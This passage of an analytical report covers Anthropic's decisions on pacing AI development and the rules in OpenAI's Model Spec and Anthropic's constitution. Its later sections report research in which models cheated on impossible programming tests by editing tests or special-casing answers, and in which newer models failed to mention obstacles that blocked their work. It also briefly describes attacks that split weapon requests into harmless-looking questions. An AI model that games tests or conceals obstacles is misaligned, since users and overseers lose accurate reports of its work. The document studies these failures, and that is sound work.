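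The words "or expect" tie this duty to expected ability. They serve the purpose intended for the sixfold buffer, but without a number. Measurements of progress lag because the research behind an acceleration is finished by the time it shows in a new model's scores. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in early November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

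On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The statements are consistent because the report assessed a single model, while the later statement concerned the direction of the research. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

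This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that people declare a threshold crossed more readily when doing so has milder consequences. Under the old policy, Anthropic had spent months explaining why its models fell short of a lower research threshold. Now it declared a higher threshold met before any model had met it. But other factors may also explain the change. AI progress had sped up, METR had just published its own assessment, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose what it knows.

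The declaration also required less of Anthropic. It triggered the company's plans for this threshold, such as keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models, but it did not require a pause. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead would apply only with clear evidence that no competitor was close, and such evidence would be hard to find when OpenAI was also handing research tasks to AI agents.

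### Slowing down anyway

Anthropic then did some of what its policy no longer required. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to work such as alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

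A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's investor documents as saying that it would not slow down on its own. The delay shows that it could, at least for six weeks. It doesn't show that Anthropic could stop for years without the consequences it fears, but how long it pauses depends on which consequences it is willing to accept, so Anthropic has to explain why it could accept a six-week delay but not a twelve-week one.

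Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. All of these are reasons to think a pause undesirable. If a worldwide pause is infeasible, that is presumably because some countries would refuse to join, which leaves open what Anthropic or the United States should do. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so he evidently thinks it can stop.

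In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland treats rivals' behavior as something a pause might change, whereas Anthropic, in its policy, mostly treats it as a fact it must adapt to, though neither can be sure how China would respond.

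Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, it would add at most 84 days of delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations.

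Anthropic can wait 60 days, so its own rule must differ from the one it proposes for everyone because waiting alone would put it at a disadvantage. A law would remove much of that disadvantage by making American competitors wait too.

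## What model specifications ask of AI systems

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Both companies phrase much of the text as instructions about what the model should or must do, as if the model had duties of its own.

### Whether an AI system can have duties

AI systems currently have no legal duties. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that before AI systems could have such duties, legislators might have to treat them as legal actors, as they do corporations. In the meantime, developers can design a system to follow the rules that would apply to a person doing the same work. For example, a system that markets a product would make no fraudulent claims, whether or not fraud law applies to the system.

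Moral duties are more disputed. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed to the relevant norms, which takes more than a habit of complying with them. To test for commitment, an experimenter changes the system's constraints, such as its memory or the accuracy of what people tell it, and checks whether it still does as well as the new constraints allow. A chess program fails the test if it becomes able to look fifty moves ahead instead of five but keeps using a strategy suited to five.

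By this standard, language models have some weak commitments. GPT-3 would correctly add 3 and 3, then agree that the answer was 7 if the user insisted, while GPT-4 kept its answer of 6. But when a user asked for a room with no elephant, many image generators drew an elephant, then drew another after apologising for the first.

Agents with commitments still make mistakes, and Fleig-Goldstein sorts these by the limitation that caused them:

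- An *excusable* limitation makes the act wrong but the agent blameless. A driver might miss a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously.
- A *forgivable* limitation leaves the agent blameworthy but still competent. The driver might miss the sign because of a bad day at work, and deserve a ticket.
- A *competence-undermining* limitation means that the agent should lose the role. A driver who is repeatedly drunk should lose their licence.

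The classification depends mainly on whether the agent could reasonably improve. This is close to "ought implies can" combined with a dynamic duty, but it gives an odd result for AI. A tendency to invent facts may be excusable in a finished model, which generally cannot retrain itself, yet still be the developer's fault, because the developer can retrain the model or build a better one.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière is more sceptical. According to Fleig-Goldstein, Millière argued in 2025 that current training produces only "shallow alignment". It reinforces surface habits, such as refusing certain requests, but does not teach models to reason about conflicts between norms. Attackers exploit this by making honesty conflict with harmlessness. On this view, GPT-4's firmness about arithmetic could be another trained habit.

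Fleig-Goldstein could answer that further tests would show how far the firmness extends. But the account implies that a toaster would be committed to making toast if it could work unplugged and order its own bread. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, and adds that weak commitments do not make a system responsible. If so, finding a commitment in a current model doesn't show that the model has a duty.

Both companies' rules also work as design requirements for the developer, so they don't depend on settling the dispute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes people, rather than the model, as the Model Spec's main audience.

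### Three kinds of requirement

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) and *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, both contain requirements that stay the same whatever a model can do, limits that reflect models' mistakes and ignorance, and aims that released models do not yet meet. The companies do not sort their rules this way, and some rules would fit in more than one category.

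| Kind of requirement | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed whatever the ability | Never help anyone create weapons of mass destruction | "Hard constraints", including one on the same weapons |
| Limited because models may err or cannot check facts | Act only within a scope agreed with the user, and do not act as a whistleblower | Do not undermine human oversight, and do not report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation |
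| Aims that models do not yet meet | Get every factual claim right | Express exactly as much confidence as the evidence supports |

### Rules that a model can always obey

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's messages to the model, then instructions from developers who build products on it, and then instructions from users. Nobody can override a root rule within a conversation, even by claiming the model is in a special testing mode.

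Most of OpenAI's root rules are prohibitions, and OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction if two root principles conflict. Anthropic similarly points out that Claude can obey all the hard constraints at once, because it can always refuse. A developer that can decline to release a model is in the same position. Such prohibitions can stay fixed as models change, because even the least capable model can refrain from acting.

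However, a model also has to recognise when a prohibition applies. An attacker can divide a request for a weapon into twenty questions that look harmless. A model could avoid ever helping by refusing every question about chemistry, but then it would be useless to chemists. Anthropic therefore applies the hard constraints only to flagrant cases, in which Claude would knowingly do the prohibited thing or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing so, and leaves less clear cases to Claude's judgement. This makes the rule possible to follow without making the model useless, but a model can obey the rule and still be tricked into helping.

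Fixed rules can still change. In the February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the top rules were "platform-level" and had the same authority as OpenAI's own messages to the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed them "root" in September 2025 and placed them above those messages. OpenAI can still rewrite a root rule, but only in the specification, not in a message that users may never see.

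### Limits for models that make mistakes

OpenAI gives two reasons for writing detailed rules even though a clever model might work out the right behaviour from general principles. First, some models are not intelligent enough to do this reliably. Second, a model usually has access only to the current conversation, and rarely has information about the user's full situation or what other safeguards exist.

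These reasons match the distinction between ability and opportunity. A more intelligent model may no longer need a rule that makes up for poor reasoning. But it still can't know whether the person asking about a patient's medication is really a nurse unless it has a way to check, such as access to the hospital's staff records. A limit based on missing information should therefore end when the information becomes available, which may be well before or after the model's reasoning improves.

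OpenAI's rules on independent action respond to both problems. The company added them in September 2025, after releasing an agent that could act on websites. Before starting a long task, the model has to agree with the user on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example, a model booking a business trip to London confirms a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. The model must not exceed the agreed scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest, but it can ask for a wider one. Within the scope, it should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, such as archiving emails instead of deleting them.

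Here greater ability led to more restrictions. OpenAI had less need of a spending rule for a chatbot that could only write about hotels.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar rules on whistleblowing, but only Anthropic marks its rule as provisional. Anthropic thinks reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right once a model has exhausted other options. But it asks Claude to rule this out "at least for now", because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no established way to handle such reports. OpenAI forbids its models to act "as an enforcer of laws or morality" and leaves any police reports to its human reviewers.

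Anthropic's wording is better because it gives reasons that someone could check later. Two of these reasons concern the model and one concerns society, so making Claude more reliable would not be enough to end the rule. Someone would also have to create a body that can receive and investigate an AI system's reports.

### A rule that became outdated

Changes in training have already made one of OpenAI's rules unnecessary. To make up for weak reasoning, OpenAI advised earlier models to write out their steps before answering hard problems that required calculation, which made a correct answer more likely. By March 2026, OpenAI said its models now learned to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers during training.

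In August 2026 OpenAI removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" (models that did not reason at length before answering) from the Model Spec. If the removed guidance included the advice on showing work, that advice stayed in the spec for nearly five months after OpenAI publicly explained why it was no longer needed.

The delay probably did little harm, since it only led to a few unnecessary lines of arithmetic. Outdated limits on independent action could do much more. For example, a model might have to wait overnight for permission to shut down a failing pump, even though it had become better than the night staff at recognising the fault.

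### Whether present reliability should limit independence

The case for limits starts from the harm that mistakes cause. Suppose a model can act at once or ask a person who would always give the right answer. Compared with asking, acting gains G if the model is right and loses L if it is wrong. As with a strict deadline, acting alone is then better on average only if the model's chance of being right is above L/(G + L).

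If a correct refundable hotel booking gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4, the model should book without asking when it is more than 80% reliable. If correctly deleting a company's only copy of a file gains 1 and wrongly deleting it loses 999, the model should ask first unless it is more than 99.9% reliable. A model that is right 95% of the time should therefore make the booking but ask before deleting the file. This supports setting separate limits for different kinds of action, as OpenAI's rules do, rather than one general level of independence.

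Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand accountants each misread one document in a hundred, they will mostly misread different ones, and colleagues can catch the errors. A thousand copies of one model may all misread the same kind of document. Anthropic gives this as a reason for caution, along with the fact that Claude often cannot verify who it is talking to.

The objection is that such a limit may stay in place after the reason for it has gone. For example, a model that never acts alone builds up no record of doing so, and its developer might then keep the limit for lack of evidence that the model is ready.

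Commercial interests can also keep a limit in place, or lead developers to relax it too early. Customers will pay for an agent that needs less supervision, so developers have reason to relax limits on spending or editing files. They have much less reason to relax a ban on whistleblowing, since the reports might concern the developer or its customers.

The objection seems right about the danger, but it does not show that the limits are wrong now. It mainly supports giving a reason for each limit and reviewing the limits regularly. Anthropic says it will "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases", but sets no measure of trust or date for a review.

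### What would justify lifting a limit

A developer can collect evidence without giving a model new powers by having the model record what it would do, letting a person make the real decision, and comparing the two once the outcome is known. The pump operator could do this for a year and count how often the model would have shut down a healthy pump or missed a failing one.

How long this takes depends on how serious a mistake would be. To be 95% confident that a model errs less than once in 1,000 decisions, the operator needs about 3,000 decisions in a row without an error. For less than once in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. Both figures assume that the recorded decisions resemble future ones, so a year of decisions made in ordinary weather is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a flood.

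Fleig-Goldstein's approach suggests also testing the model under pressure, for example with a false sensor reading, a tight deadline or a message from someone pretending to be a manager. If the model's decisions get worse, the operator learns in which conditions a person is still needed.

These tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in actual use. OpenAI tells its models to act as if their actions have real effects, even when they are probably in a simulation. Models may not follow this instruction, so developers also need to compare test results with behaviour in actual use.

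A developer can then lift the limit in stages, and should lift it last for irreversible actions. Under OpenAI's system, for example, a user could let the model spend $100 without asking, then $1,000, and go back to $100 if something goes wrong.

At present the developers judge the evidence. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several parts of the company approve the final version. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments on its constitution, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, but the company decides what goes in it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* begins with the question of how and when Anthropic will amend the document. Kolt and colleagues object more generally that developers' choice of principles is often opaque and gets too little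 public scrutiny.

A model should not decide its own limits. OpenAI tells its models not to let users argue them out of higher-level rules, even if a user claims that thousands of people will die otherwise. If a model could drop a limit whenever it found an argument convincing, its safety would depend on its ability to spot bad arguments. The model's opinion of a limit could still be useful evidence, especially if the model can point to cases where the limit did harm.

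For ordinary tasks, the user who would bear the loss is probably the best judge, within bounds that the developer sets. When mistakes would harm other people, as with the pump or a false accusation of fraud, an outside evaluator should see the test results and be able to recommend lifting or keeping a limit. The developer's commercial interests would then have less influence on either recommendation.

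### Aims that models do not yet meet

In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to ensure that all their factual claims about the world are correct. No language model can do this, and OpenAI admits that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It usually writes the document to describe behaviour "0-3 months ahead of the present". Some of the requirements are therefore duties based on the abilities OpenAI expects its models to have within a few months, whereas a legislature might have to forecast abilities several years ahead.

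Because the forecast is so short, OpenAI is unlikely to demand something that turns out to be impossible. But a target that is always three months away gives the public little idea of what the company thinks a good model would eventually do, and the company controls how fast the target moves. The requirement on factual claims is more useful in this respect, because people can judge every model by it, however imperfect the model is.

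OpenAI also measures how well its models follow its specification. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six models on 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific requirements. For instance, a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. The model complies if it writes one. An AI grader scored each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance.

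| Model | Share of responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Even the best model, GPT-5 Thinking, failed on about 65 of the 596 conversations, although these were simple, everyday ones with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so the grading may have favoured its own reading of the rules. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading instructions against human judgements, but they warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

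The comparison is also slightly unfair to older models, because OpenAI wrote some of the requirements after it had trained them. Under the Model Spec, each model should follow the version it was trained on and ignore later ones. By that rule, GPT-4o had no duty to meet some of the standards it failed. OpenAI believes the timing had only a small effect on the results.

OpenAI gives several reasons for the remaining failures. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. It can never cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere. More training can correct the lag but still won't cover every situation, so a developer also has to decide what a model should do when it cannot meet the standard.

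### Asking a model for what it cannot do

The October 2025 Model Spec contains a version of "ought implies can". A model normally has to follow every applicable instruction, but it should ignore one beyond its capabilities. It must then say explicitly that it cannot carry out that instruction, and do whatever else the user asked.

One of OpenAI's examples involves MD5, a formula that turns any text into a string of 32 characters and is hard to compute without a suitable program. If a user asks for the MD5 of an unusual word, the model should say that it is not sure and recommend a tool, rather than invent 32 plausible characters. In another example, the model is given a difficult mathematics problem. It should make a serious attempt and then report that it failed, rather than simply answer that the question is too hard.

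OpenAI ranks the possible results like this, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Many of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting that it does not know, so it does better if it always guesses. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore get models that guess.

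Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The average score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with 60% confidence would score −0.6 on average by answering and should respond "I don't know" instead.

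OpenAI illustrated the difference by comparing two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns show the result of applying the formula to 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without a penalty | Score with a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |

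Without a penalty, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The penalised scores are only illustrative, because the models answered without being given the threshold. Both might have answered less often with it.

The argument explains why a model might guess instead of admitting ignorance. It does not show that better scoring would eliminate false statements, because a model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer will give it under either scoring system.

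### Tests that no honest program can pass

Programming allows a stricter experiment, because researchers can make a task impossible and be certain that it is. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini took existing programming problems and changed their automatic tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, if the description calls for a program that adds two numbers, a test might pass only if the program returns 5 for 2 + 2.

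One set of problems changes the expected answer in a test, and another adds a test that contradicts an existing one. A program that follows the description will fail, so a model can pass only by cheating, and its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on repairs to real software when a test had been changed, and 54% of the time on repairs with contradictory tests. o3 cheated on 49% of the repairs with contradictory tests. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result, or changed what the program counted as "equal". More capable models generally cheated more often.

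The researchers then gave the models a way to stop and flag a problem for a person, which reduced the cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. So most of the cheating was avoidable. The models could not do what the user had asked, but they could report the contradiction, and they usually did once they had an obvious way to.

The effect on users could be large. Suppose that 10 of every 100 tasks are impossible, and that a model completes the other 90 correctly and reports the impossible ones unless it cheats. If it cheats on 54% of the impossible tasks, about one in 18 of the tasks it presents as finished is a fake. If it cheats on 9%, about one in 100 is a fake. The model solves the same number of tasks in both cases, but users can rely on its results much more in the second.

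Two newer OpenAI models have a related problem. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. If these instructions were enough to prevent many of the omissions, the models could probably have reported those obstacles without them.

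### The duty to report an inability

When a model cannot do a task, it can usually still tell the user. A developer can write this option into the instruction. "Make the program pass every test" may be impossible, while "make the program pass every test without breaking the description, or explain why you cannot" leaves the model something it can do. The second instruction resembles a conditional duty, because the model can obey it by reporting the problem. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

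Even this duty has limits, because a model cannot report a mistake it has not detected. If it misremembers a date with complete confidence, only an outside check will find the error. But a model that looks for a file and fails to find it can report that the file is missing. Developers should therefore be much less tolerant of unreported obstacles than of undetected mistakes.

A model can also say it can't do something that it can. A developer that rewards every "I can't" may get a model that gives up on difficult work. Under Kalai's formula with a threshold of 99%, a model would lose 99 points for each wrong answer, so it would decline to answer even when it was 95% sure. That might be right for a question about a drug dose, but it would make the model nearly useless for suggesting the cause of a software fault, where the user can easily check the suggestion.

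Another difficulty is that OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allows some false reports of ignorance. If a user describes steps for making a chemical weapon and asks whether the model knows of a use for them, the model may say it is not aware of any. This is meant to stop people from confirming dangerous information by seeing which questions the model refuses. The exception may be justified for weapons, but it leaves users unable to always tell whether a model lacks information or is not allowed to reveal it. The exception covers only dangerous or explicitly confidential information, so it usually does not permit a model to hide a missing file or a contradictory test.
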